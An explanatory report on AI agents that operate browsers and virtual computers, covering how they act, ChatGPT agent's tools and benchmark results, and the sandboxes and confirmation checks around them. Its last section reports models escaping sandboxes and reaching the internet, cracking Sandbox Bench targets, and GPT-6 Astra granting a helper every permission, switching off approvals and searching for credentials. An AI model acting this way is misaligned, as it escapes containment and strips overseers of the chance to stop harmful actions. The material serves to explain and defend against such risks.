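# AI agents that control a browser and a virtual computer: what they can do and where they fail

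## How an AI agent operates a computer

An AI agent that operates a computer combines a language model, which chooses actions, with software that performs them. An action might be clicking a button on a web page or typing a figure into a spreadsheet. People use these agents to fill in forms, compare products, test websites and move data between programs that aren't otherwise connected. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a public test version of such an agent in October 2024. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in January 2025, and Google now offers the same ability with its Gemini models.

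A language model takes in text, and nowadays images, and produces text, so it cannot click on anything by itself. It becomes an agent when a program called the harness runs it in a loop. The model chooses an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again until the task ends. The harness also supplies the model's tools and controls how much of the earlier work stays in the model's input. "Computer use" usually means that the agent acts through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would.

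### The observe-and-act loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, describes the loop. The harness first sends the model the user's request and a list of 17 permitted actions, including `screenshot`, `left_click`, `scroll` and `type`. The model replies with a tool call, a structured record that names one action and its parameters, such as `left_click` with the coordinate [512, 742]. The harness performs the action and sends back a result, which is an image for a screenshot and can be just "OK" for a click. The loop stops when the model replies in ordinary text without a tool call, or when the harness reaches a limit, which is ten rounds in Anthropic's sample code and twenty in OpenAI's.

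The model does not operate the computer directly, and its record of the computer's state can become outdated. OpenAI reminds developers that the conversation and the machine keep separate state, so resuming an old conversation does not restore a closed browser session or a login. The model may then be working from a description of a page that is no longer open.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) write the same loop as a formula in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*. The agent is a policy π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c), a rule that selects an action a at step t based on the latest observation o, the internal state h carried over from earlier steps, the user's goal g and the constraints c ("spend no more than £40"). The observation is always partial. One window may hide another, a file may have changed since the agent last opened it, and a permission prompt may appear after the model has chosen a plan.

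In Anthropic's sample code, the history h is mostly the conversation so far, which the harness sends again with every request. This gets expensive because each screenshot takes up roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens (units of model input, such as word fragments). On a long task, the harness has to shorten the history, and the model may lose details it needs later.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the price of a particular kettle on a shop's website and enter it in cell B2 of a spreadsheet already open on the agent's desktop. The shop and the numbers are invented, but the actions and their formats come from Anthropic's desktop guide and its companion for web pages, *Browser use tool*. A harness can offer both sets of actions at once.

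The model first receives the request and the lists of actions. It returns two calls, `navigate` with the shop's address and `read_page` with a filter that limits the output to the parts of the page a visitor can operate. The harness opens the page and sends back the tab's title and address, followed by lines of text such as `textbox "Search" [ref_3]` and `button "Search" [ref_4]`.

The model then returns three calls together: click on `ref_3`, type the kettle's name, and press Enter. The harness runs them in order. If the click fails, the harness must skip the other two and report that it did so, because the typing would otherwise go into whatever field was active. If all three work, the model receives three short acknowledgements and the tab's new address. It has not yet received any content from the results page, so it calls `get_page_text`, and the harness returns the visible text. This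 includes the kettle's name and two prices, £42.00 and £34.99. The model has to work out that the lower one is the current price.

For the spreadsheet, the model switches to the desktop actions and calls `screenshot`. The harness returns an image. The model locates cell B2 in it and returns four calls: `left_click` at [212, 268], `type` with the text 34.99, `key` with Return, and another `screenshot`. The harness returns three acknowledgements and a new image. If the figure is in B2, the model sends `ctrl+s` to save, checks the screen once more and replies to the user with the price in a sentence. That reply contains no tool call, so the loop ends. The full record of an attempt, with each observation and action in order, is called a trajectory.

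The "OK" acknowledgement means only that the harness clicked, so a click that landed on B3 by mistake would also return "OK". Only the last screenshot can reveal the mistake, and Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking. It recommends instructing the model to take a screenshot after each step and state whether the step succeeded. Anthropic also lists spreadsheets as a weakness of the tool, because selecting single cells can require finer mouse control and complicated operations may take several tries.

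### Screenshots and coordinates

In the kettle task, the agent used several ways of observing and acting. Screenshots work with the widest range of software, since nearly all software made for people draws something on a screen. The model receives an image and answers with a position. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, Claude counts how many pixels across and down the cursor has to move, and training it to count accurately was critical. Google's models instead give both coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1000, and the harness converts them to pixels. On a screen of 1440 by 900 pixels, a click at (450, 120) lands at pixel (648, 108). Recent Gemini models also attach a stated intent to each action, such as "Click the search box to type the destination", so a developer can compare the click with it.

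When clicks miss, the harness is often at fault. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) identifies mismatched scales as the primary cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. If the harness shrinks a screen of 3840 by 2160 pixels to 1280 by 720 but doesn't multiply the model's coordinates by three, nearly every click misses, however good the model is. Shrinking also removes detail, so a checkbox 16 pixels wide becomes about 5 pixels wide. The `zoom` action addresses this loss by returning part of the screen at full resolution.

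Other failures come from timing. Anthropic compares the model's view to a flipbook, because the model sees a series of screenshots and misses a notification that appears and vanishes between two of them. Chen and colleagues point out that a button can move or change its meaning between the moment the agent looks and the moment it acts. An agent can also appear to fail at a simple drop-down menu because the menu is missing from its image. Some of these menus belong to the operating system rather than the page, so a picture of the browser's contents leaves them out.

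Early systems were bad at reading exact text from pixels. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test in which Operator, the company's first browser agent, had to find an Ebola virus genome in a public archive and report the first 60 letters. It reached the right page in all ten attempts but never reported the letters correctly. When handling Bitcoin addresses and passwords for programs, it almost always read the characters off the screen instead of copying and pasting them.

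OpenAI also tested Operator on programming and command-line tasks. Operator created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, compared with 86% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI adapted the tasks to a graphical desktop for Operator, which scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on two of the other tasks. After inspecting Operator's failures, however, OpenAI attributed them to the visual input and the cursor. Small errors in a text editor accumulated until the agent spent its remaining time trying to fix them.

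### Page structure and plain text

Browsers also maintain an accessibility tree, a structured description of a page's headings, links, buttons and fields that screen readers for blind people rely on. A harness can pass this tree to the model as text, with a reference for each element. In the kettle task, `ref_3` would still point to the search box if an advertisement loaded above it and pushed it down the page, whereas a pixel coordinate would no longer match. The tree of a typical page also often takes fewer tokens than a screenshot. Playwright, a software library for automating browsers, gives agents snapshots of this kind as their normal view of a page.

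References go stale, though. In Playwright, a reference lasts until the page changes. After that, an action that uses it fails with an error that suggests taking a new snapshot. With Anthropic's tool, the developer's harness has to detect stale references because Anthropic's servers cannot. A harness that renumbers the elements without warning could click the wrong button and report success.

The tree may have no useful entries for some content, such as a map or chart drawn as a single picture, an embedded video, or a view of a remote desktop. For these, the model has to use screenshots and coordinates.

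Plain text is simpler still, and it suits articles, documentation and other long reading. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes an agent with a text browser for this purpose and a visual browser for sites that need clicking. But text alone gives the model nothing to click on. It also drops the layout, so a crossed-out price and its replacement can appear as two ordinary numbers. Simple text fetchers may also miss content that a page's scripts add after it loads.

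### Terminal commands and API calls

In a terminal, or command line, the model returns a command or short program as text, and the harness runs it and sends back the output. For the kettle task, a few lines of Python could write 34.99 into cell B2 and read it back without opening a window. The same code would work for a thousand products. But a terminal is little help with a program that can only be used through a window, or a website that accepts changes only through its own forms.

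Chen and colleagues note that commands compress many small steps into one, which tends to make the work faster and easier to log, but each mistake can do more damage. A stray click will often just open the wrong menu, while a wrong folder name in a delete command can remove a year's files. However, a single click on "Confirm" can be just as destructive.

OpenAI now recommends that GPT-6 Astra, one of its flagship models of 2026, write scripts that move the mouse or operate the browser. One call can contain a loop or a condition, such as "go to the next page until the product appears". The older method, which uses separate records for clicking and typing, is still available but needs a new reply from the model every few clicks.

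An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another without using a screen. If the kettle spreadsheet were in cloud storage, a single request could name the document, the cell and the new value, and the reply would confirm the change or give an error. Products usually package these links as connectors for services such as email, calendars and file storage. Connectors are precise, but many services have none, and others may expose only some of their functions. At its launch, ChatGPT agent could read a calendar or an inbox through a connector, but it could change something there only after the user logged in through the browser.

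### The machine, the tests and the training

Developers usually give an agent its own computer. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software on another computer, with its own operating system and files. A sandbox is any isolated environment that limits which files, networks and accounts the agent can reach. A virtual machine can serve as a sandbox, and so can lighter arrangements. Anthropic's sample version is a container, a sealed-off compartment within an existing system, with a Linux desktop, the Firefox browser and the LibreOffice office programs. Its display is also virtual, with no monitor attached, and the harness takes screenshots from memory.

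Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. For computer use, companies have most often cited OSWorld, which consists of tasks on a full desktop.

Developers commonly train these agents through imitation learning, in which a model learns to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations, and reinforcement learning, in which it makes its own attempts and is rewarded for those that succeed. OpenAI used both for Operator. Supervised learning, partly on demonstrations by human trainers, taught it to read screens and click accurately, and reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning and its recovery from errors.

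### From October 2024 to late 2026

Anthropic launched computer use on 22 October 2024 with a new version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reports that the model scored 14.9% on OSWorld using only screenshots, compared with 7.8% for the next-best system. It scored 22.0% when allowed more steps. The model had difficulty scrolling, dragging and zooming. While Anthropic's staff were filming demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long recording and lost the footage. In another demonstration, it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

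OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025. *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the model behind it, reports that the model scored 38.1% on OSWorld, where people score 72.4%. In repeated trials, Operator entered a shopping list into a to-do application in ten attempts out of ten. It found a concert hall in London in eight attempts out of ten when the request spelled out the hours and mentioned the site's filters, and in three out of ten when it did not. Ten attempts are too few for a precise rate, but the gap is wide for such a small change of wording.

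On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with a text browser, a terminal and connectors on one virtual computer. GPT-5.4, released on 5 March 2026, was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with built-in computer use; the company's earlier computer-use models were specialised. AlgeriaTech's *The Model That Wants Your Mouse* called it the first such commercial model from any company, overlooking Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's *Computer use*, an earlier edition of its developer guide, says that GPT-5.4 received new training for this work and that later models will build on it.

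As of late 2026, computer use is a selling point of the flagship models. Anthropic's current set of desktop actions, which its version number dates to August 2026, works with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's guide lists GPT-6 Astra first, and Google's guide covers browsers, phones and desktops. Anthropic still lists scrolling among the limitations, and now suggests trying the Page Down key in applications where scrolling has no effect.

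## ChatGPT agent: two browsers, a terminal and connectors in one system

ChatGPT agent grew out of two products that OpenAI released about two weeks apart in early 2025. Operator could use a website by clicking, typing and scrolling, but it read long articles poorly and could not write a detailed report. Deep research searched the web, read pages as text and produced a long report with citations, but it could not fill in a form, set a search filter or get past a login. In July 2025, OpenAI combined their abilities in one model.

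### Why OpenAI merged the two products

Isa Fulford, Casey Chu and Edward Sun, who helped build the agent, explained the merger in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*. A colleague had gone through the prompts people typed into Operator and found that many involved research, such as "Research this trip for me, then book it." Operator could do the booking, but deep research was better suited to the research. Many deep research users wanted it to read paywalled articles, which it could not open because it had no way to log in.

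Fulford and Chu said the deep research team had three or four researchers and the computer use team had six to eight. The two teams had worked together for only a few months, and Fulford called the result the most basic version they could have made together.

The model belongs to the same family as OpenAI's reasoning model o3, according to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). OpenAI put all the tools in one virtual machine, gave the model hard tasks and rewarded it for finishing them correctly and efficiently. OpenAI did not write rules for when to use each tool, and Chu says the model learned this by itself.

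### The tools and their limits

The visual browser, which came from Operator, lets the agent use search filters and look at product photographs. Fulford used the agent to shop for clothes, which requires the model to see the items. Chu said that clicking had become much more accurate since January and that the agent could now fill out forms reliably. It still had trouble with the pop-up calendars that many sites use for choosing dates. Fulford called date picking the hardest task of all and could not explain why.

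The text browser came from deep research and is much faster for searching and reading. Sun gave the example of booking a restaurant, which takes both browsers. The agent can find restaurants in the text browser, but it needs the visual browser to look at photos of the food. It also needs the visual browser to check for free tables, because sites usually load availability with JavaScript, the programming language that runs inside web pages.

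In the terminal, the agent could run code, analyse data and produce spreadsheets and slides. During shopping tasks it sometimes opened the terminal to work out a budget. At launch, OpenAI let the terminal use the network only to download images and certain datasets, such as commonly used government ones, so a script could not submit a form or upload a file to a website. The restriction was one of several defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a web page to make the agent act against its user.

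At launch, connectors could only read data from services such as Gmail, GitHub and Google Drive. To let the agent send a reply or move a meeting, the user had to take over the visual browser and log in. OpenAI does not store what a user types during a takeover, and the model never receives the password. The agent could then act on the account by clicking through it as a person would, with the difficulties that clicking involves.

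OpenAI also included an image generator, which the agent could use to decorate slides. But the company launched the agent with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations turned off, again as a precaution against prompt injection.

### One computer behind all the tools

All of these tools run on one virtual computer hosted by OpenAI and share its files. In OpenAI's example, the model opens a page in one of the browsers, downloads a file, changes it with a terminal command, and views the output in the visual browser.

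Suppose the file is a table of sales figures, downloaded to a folder on the virtual computer. The model then writes a few lines of code that open the table, add up the sales by region and save a chart as a new file. When the model opens the chart in the visual browser, it receives a picture and can detect, for instance, that two labels overlap. It can then go back to the terminal, change one line of the code and check the new chart.

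Between these steps the model needs little more than the file's name. If each tool ran on a separate computer with no shared files, the model would have to copy the table itself by reading it as text and writing it out again. Ten thousand rows would take up much of its input, and any copying error would change the data. Operator failed at this kind of copying when it had to report 60 letters of a genome from the screen.

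The virtual computer also persists after the task ends. Chu told Sequoia Capital that a user can return to it, ask for a correction or take control. The user can also interrupt during the task, for example to add that the shoes must be blue, and the agent continues without losing its progress. The agent can also ask the user to clarify a request or log in to a site.

One OpenAI employee asked ChatGPT agent to estimate the company's valuation from public information. It worked for 28 minutes and returned a financial model in a spreadsheet, a written summary and a slide deck. Chu had just seen a run last an hour, the longest he could remember. Sun said the model could work past the normal limit on its input because it had tools for documenting its work as it went.

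### One request, from calendar to briefing

At launch, OpenAI suggested asking the agent to check the user's calendar and prepare a briefing on upcoming client meetings, using recent news. The steps below follow OpenAI's description of the tools, but the clients and details are invented.

The agent starts with the calendar connector. One request returns the titles, times and guests of the week's meetings as text, from which the agent picks out three clients. The visual browser could reach the same calendar, but the user would first have to log in, and the agent would then have to read small boxes in a week view that often cuts off long titles.

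The text browser is the better choice for the news. The agent searches for each client by name and reads perhaps a dozen articles, none of which require clicking. One client publishes its quarterly sales on an interactive page where visitors choose a region from a menu, and the text browser returns little more than the heading. The agent opens the page in the visual browser instead, selects the region and finds a link to download the figures. If a useful article requires a subscription, the agent asks the user to take over and log in.

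The figures are now in a file on the virtual computer, so the agent switches to the terminal. There it runs a short program that calculates the change since last year, draws a chart and puts both into a document with the news summaries. The agent could do this with a mouse in a spreadsheet program, but it would have to click the right cell every time. It then checks the document's layout in the visual browser.

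If the user then asks to move Thursday's meeting to Friday, the agent needs the visual browser again, because the calendar connector is read-only. The user logs in, and the agent opens the meeting and may well have to choose the new day in the kind of pop-up calendar that Fulford complained about. A person would probably find this the easiest part of the job. The user can also schedule the briefing to repeat every Monday morning.

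### The launch results

OpenAI published results on eight tests with the launch. They apply to the July 2025 model, which OpenAI has since replaced. The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, lists GPT-5.1 and other later models as available.

BrowseComp, which OpenAI had published earlier in 2025, tests whether an agent can find information that is hard to locate on the web. LLM Stats' *BrowseComp Long Context 128k*, a page on a variant of the test, gives its size as 1,266 questions, all with short answers that are easy to check. ChatGPT agent scored 68.9%, a record at the time and 17.4 percentage points more than deep research. Doing well takes persistence and clever searching. The test covers the research half of the merged product but little of what came from Operator, because it doesn't involve buying, booking or changing anything.

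SpreadsheetBench asks a system to edit spreadsheets taken from real situations. OpenAI ran all 912 questions and obtained these scores:

| System | Cell-level tasks | Sheet-level tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.9% | 18.3% | 16.8% |
| Copilot in Excel | 23.3% | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 22.4% | 24.6% | 23.3% |
| ChatGPT agent | 38.3% | 30.5% | 35.3% |
| ChatGPT agent, editing the spreadsheet file directly | 50.6% | 37.5% | 45.5% |
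| People | 75.6% | 65.0% | 71.3% |

The figures for Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, come from Excel on Windows, while OpenAI tested its own systems with LibreOffice on a Mac. The difference in software probably matters little, since GPT-4o scored only about 1.5 points lower in LibreOffice than in Excel. Direct access to the file had a much larger effect, raising the agent's score by ten points, but the agent still scored about 26 points below people. OpenAI's table uses the more lenient of the benchmark's two scoring rules. Under the stricter rule, GPT-4o's score drops from 16.8% to 13.4%.

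OpenAI reported that the agent beat the human score by a significant margin on DSBench, a set of realistic data science tasks in analysis and modelling. Sun went further and called the model superhuman in some research tasks. But the same agent is far behind people in spreadsheets, possibly because it can solve a data science task entirely with its own code, whereas editing someone else's spreadsheet means working within a layout and formulas it did not choose.

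OpenAI's internal test of knowledge work came closest to ordinary office assignments. Experts from various occupations supplied the tasks, which included a competitive analysis of urgent care providers, a detailed loan repayment schedule and a search for water wells that could supply a green hydrogen plant. Top performers in each field did the same tasks, and experts compared the agent's work with theirs. The agent's work was as good or better in roughly half the cases, and this held across tasks that take people different lengths of time.

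That is a strong result against a demanding comparison, but OpenAI chose both the tasks and the judges. Outside tests have been less favourable, even to much later models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. The two results are not directly comparable. An agent can produce the better document half the time and still be too unreliable to employ, because someone has to find and fix the problems in the other half of its work.

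A second internal test covered the work of junior investment bankers, such as modeling a large company's three main financial statements. Graders checked each piece of work against hundreds of criteria, and the agent scored well above deep research and o3. On WebArena, a test of tasks on websites, the agent scored higher than the o3-based version of Operator's model.

On the other two tests, the agent scored 41.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions across many subjects, and 27.4% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished math problems that can take mathematicians hours or days. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam rose to 44.4% when OpenAI let it try each question up to eight times and kept the answer in which it expressed the most confidence. Because the agent had web access and the exam's answers may be online, OpenAI blocked sites where it had caught models cheating. It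 also used another model to look for attempts that had found a published answer, and counted those as wrong.

Having more tools did not improve every result. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the agent answered 91.4% correctly, compared with 95.4% for o3 with browsing. OpenAI found cases where the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible errors in the answer key, for instance where Wikipedia may be wrong. These cases explain some of the gap, but OpenAI did not say how much. The agent also scored slightly lower on PersonQA, which asks for facts about people, with 94.3% against 96.6%, and OpenAI offered no similar explanation.

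### Weaknesses OpenAI acknowledged

OpenAI released the slideshow feature as a beta and warned that slides could look rudimentary, especially when the agent had no existing document to start from. Presentations sometimes looked different when exported to PowerPoint than they had in ChatGPT's viewer. Users could upload a spreadsheet for the agent to edit or use as a template, but they could not yet do this with a slideshow, so they could not ask it to update last month's deck. OpenAI had focused first on structure, so that the text, charts and shapes on a slide stayed editable, and was already training a more polished version.

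The agent was slow enough that Chu described the intended user as someone willing to wait half an hour for a detailed report. Subscribers to Pro, the most expensive individual plan, could send it 400 messages a month, and other paying users could send 40. At launch, it was not available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

### From ChatGPT agent to ChatGPT Work

Operator's own website was due to close within weeks of the launch, while deep research stayed available as a separate option. OpenAI then added the agent's abilities to several products. On 21 October 2025 it launched Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in and an agent mode that could do tasks such as ordering groceries. Testers at Ars Technica found that tasks in agent mode tended to stop after a few minutes, and they repeated the complaint in *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026).

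OpenAI's more lasting line of development was Codex, its coding agent. Coding agents already work with files and a terminal, which many office jobs also require. Codex gained computer use as well. By July 2026, more than 5 million people used it each week, over a million of them for tasks outside software development.

On 22 April 2026 OpenAI released workspace agents, which run on Codex in the cloud. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that a team sets up once and then shares. A sales team's agent might research new leads and draft follow-up emails, while another collects data every Friday and writes a report. The agents can run on a schedule or answer requests in the messaging app Slack. They can keep a memory, which ChatGPT agent could not do at launch, and they can edit spreadsheets, send emails and add calendar events through connected applications. Whoever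 sets up an agent can make it ask for permission before such steps. In the client briefing, a workspace agent could move the Thursday meeting through a connected calendar, without opening a browser.

ChatGPT Work followed on 9 July 2026, with GPT-5.6 as its model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes it as an agent that can work on a project for hours and produce documents, slides, spreadsheets and small web applications. OpenAI reports that its finance staff used it to cut the time needed to close the monthly accounts and prepare the forecast from days to hours. On the web, it works in a cloud environment. In the desktop application, it has a built-in browser and can also use the user's files and programs, clicking and typing in the background. A wrong click in the desktop version can therefore affect files on the user's laptop, which could not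 happen with ChatGPT agent because it worked only on a remote computer.

OpenAI announced the end of Atlas on the same day. According to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, the browser would stop working on 9 August 2026 and its agent functions would move into ChatGPT and Codex. PPC Land, a trade publication for marketers, links the decision to weak usage. In May 2026, Atlas accounted for 20.3% of the AI agent web traffic that HUMAN Security measured, compared with about 47% for Comet, a rival browser from Perplexity. Weak usage is a plausible motive, but OpenAI said only that it was building on what it had learned from Atlas.

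OpenAI has marked the 2025 launch announcement of ChatGPT agent as outdated and directs readers to newer products for this kind of work, but it calls none of these products the official successor. It describes workspace agents as an evolution of GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users could already make, and traces ChatGPT Work to Codex.

### BrowseComp scores in 2026

ChatGPT agent set a record on BrowseComp, but leading models now score far higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. On 1,266 questions, the scores correspond to about 394 wrong answers for ChatGPT agent and 108 for GPT-6 Astra. The top three models are within 1.1 points of each other, or roughly 14 questions, so the test no longer separates them well. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting, so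 an ordinary user may get somewhat lower results.

Progress on slides and spreadsheets is harder to measure with one number. GPT-6 Astra's training included following a company's existing templates, which ChatGPT agent could not do for slideshows at launch. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises better professional documents and computer use from the two models, which it released in November 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) summarizes that announcement and includes no BrowseComp score. It reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. GPT-6 Astra had scored 59.3%, so the newer model's score would be about 64.5%.

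## The sandbox around the agent and the checks on its actions

Developers limit the harm an agent can do by isolating it in a sandbox and adding checks on the actions the sandbox still allows, such as asking the user before a purchase. OpenAI used both for ChatGPT agent to address three risks: web pages that mislead the agent (prompt injection), the agent's own mistakes, and users who ask for something harmful.

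### The limits on ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent runs on a virtual machine on OpenAI's servers, so deleting the wrong folder or downloading something harmful damages only that machine, not the user's own computer. The agent can lose or expose only what the user has given it access to by uploading a file, connecting an account or logging in to a site. For many people that will include their inbox, so the risk is still considerable.

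The terminal's download-only network access makes it harder for data to leave the machine. OpenAI allowed the terminal to send GET requests, which fetch pages and images, but not POST requests, which normally carry form entries and uploads. A program can also send data out by writing it into the address it requests, so the short list of permitted downloads matters too. The visual browser has to submit forms, so it could not work under this rule. OpenAI only blocked it from certain websites associated with harmful or illegal activity.

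ChatGPT's memory can hold facts from months of conversations, such as a health condition or an employer's name, that have nothing to do with the current task. With memory off, a misleading page could not extract these facts, but information in the current conversation or connected accounts was still at risk.

The takeover mode protects passwords because the model never receives them and so cannot repeat them. After the login, however, a website usually identifies the browser by a cookie, a small file stored in it, and does not require the password again. The agent can then read messages or place orders until the session ends. Read-only connectors similarly reduced the risk of mistakes. The agent could not delete a calendar entry through the connector, but it could read every entry and type the contents into a form elsewhere.

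### Remote machines, containers and the user's own computer

To escape a virtual machine, a program would have to exploit a flaw in the software that simulates it. A container starts faster and uses less memory than a virtual machine, but it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host computer. A flaw in the kernel can therefore let a program escape.

Either can run on a remote server or on the user's laptop, and the location may matter more to the user than the type. If an agent deletes the wrong folder while tidying up on ChatGPT agent's remote machine, the user loses copies. An agent in a container on a laptop could delete any folder the container can write to, and those may be the originals. An agent that controls the whole desktop could delete any folder that the user could.

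An agent in the user's own browser also starts with the user's logins, so mail, bank and shop accounts may already be open. This is convenient because the user doesn't have to take control to log in, but it removes the step where the user of a remote browser decides which accounts the agent can use.

In a 2025 conference talk summarised by AI Engineer, Fouad Matin of OpenAI recommended giving the agent its own computer as the first practical safeguard. For Codex in ChatGPT, that computer is an isolated container. Matin was most concerned about prompt injection and stolen data, but he also listed dangers that don't require an attack on the agent's instructions. A coding agent can accidentally install a malicious software package or write code with a security hole.

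Developers can also restrict an agent that works on the user's machine. OpenAI has described the settings its own staff use for Codex. Codex must run in a sandbox where commands can either only read files or also write to listed folders. The network policy allows expected sites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex fetches web pages from OpenAI's cache rather than from the sites themselves. However, the example settings make a whole development folder writable, so a bad command could still delete every project in it.

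*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) examines an agent that people run on their own machines. The paper argues that agents of this type are insecure by default because a single loop combines untrusted input, independent action, installable extensions and privileged system access. An ordinary email program also receives untrusted input, but it does not carry out requests in the messages.

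Putting such an agent in a virtual machine solves only part of the problem. According to OpenClaw's documentation, many agents keep their credentials (passwords and access keys) in the same process that runs commands. A virtual machine around that process does not separate the credentials from the commands. OpenClaw keeps the credentials in a trusted gateway and runs commands in a separate, untrusted environment. A faulty script there cannot copy the key to an email account, although it might still get the gateway to send an email. The documentation promotes OpenClaw's own product, but it also cites OpenAI's adoption of the same separation in its developer kit for agents in 2026.

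*Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* (November 2026) describes how OpenAI protects agents that keep running between tasks. OpenAI combines the Codex sandbox with trusted services that control the agent from outside, an automatic reviewer, an identity for the agent, and tools for observing what the agent does. Because the agent has its own identity, it doesn't have to use an employee's, and the company's records can show whether the agent or the employee changed a file.

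### What developers document

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. It found documented sandboxing or virtual machines for only nine, mostly developer command-line tools and browser agents. Another nine had no documented guardrails.

Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four agents that act on their own had none: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Companies that sell tools for building business agents often leave protection to the customer. HubSpot Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but a customer can set up an agent that starts automatically and works without approval. Perplexity's Comet browser had no documented sandboxing and lacked the approval steps that ChatGPT agent has.

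Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so a gap in the Index may mean that a company has a sandbox but has not described it. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Whether a sandbox is missing or just undescribed hardly matters to customers, because they can't rely on a protection they can't find out about.

### Failures of containment in 2026

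Containment failed at OpenAI more than once in 2026. In the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI models went beyond the limits of a test while working on difficult cybersecurity problems. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

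OpenAI believes, based on its own tests afterwards, that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, the weak point was in research, where OpenAI sometimes runs models without the protections it gives customers' agents.

By 23 October OpenAI had announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the new arrangements. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually test the containment, and it reviews each model before staff may use it and again before release.

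Using the models as testers makes sense because they have become much better at this work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from Sandbox Bench, which has 22 targets, including three proxies that filter outgoing network traffic. GPT-6 Astra succeeded against ten targets, including one of the proxies, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded against one target. A sandbox strong enough for the agents of 2025 may therefore be too weak for those of late 2026.

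OpenAI can train a model offline, but an agent that books restaurants needs the live web. Its users therefore have to rely on weaker barriers than disconnection and on checks of individual actions.

### Harm through permitted channels

Even a perfect sandbox has to allow the actions a task requires, so it can't stop the agent from getting them wrong. If a user asks for a train ticket for Friday and the agent buys one for Saturday, the isolation has still worked, because the agent stayed on its machine and the railway's website received a valid order from a logged-in customer. Similarly, a sandbox that lets the agent send email won't stop it from attaching the wrong file. To catch either mistake, a person or an automated check has to compare the action with what the user wanted.

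The agent may also have the technical means to do things nobody approved. To estimate how often agents do such things in coding work, OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra redo the last turn of each of 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex. Another model simulated the results of Astra's commands. In one task, an employee had asked for a helper that would run every hour, fix failing code checks and merge the fixes when they met certain conditions. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, code and task systems. It also turned off approval for individual actions, so nobody would have had a chance to stop a mistaken one.

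Such cases were rare. An automatic monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts, or 0.063%, as serious, meaning behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. GPT-5.6 Sol had 73. But the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

### Confirmations and Watch Mode

Operator already asked for confirmation before critical actions, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to do the same before finalising anything that affects the outside world, such as a purchase or an email. The agent pauses, and the user can inspect the current page, correct it or let the agent continue. In the ticket example, the user could notice the word "Saturday" during this pause.

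OpenAI measured confirmation recall, the share of relevant actions for which the agent asked for confirmation first. ChatGPT agent scored 91.0%, about the same as the two versions of Operator, which scored 90.8% and 92.1%. OpenAI considers 91.0% an underestimate because many of the supposed failures were confirmations wrongly counted as missing. On critical actions, the agent scored 100.0% for both financial transactions and permission changes (on a shared document, for example), and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

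These are good results for the actions that matter most, but recall doesn't count unnecessary questions, and OpenAI published no figure for those. An agent that asked before every click would score 100% but be useless. The score also doesn't measure whether people read what they approve, and someone who has approved twenty correct purchases may not look closely at the next one.

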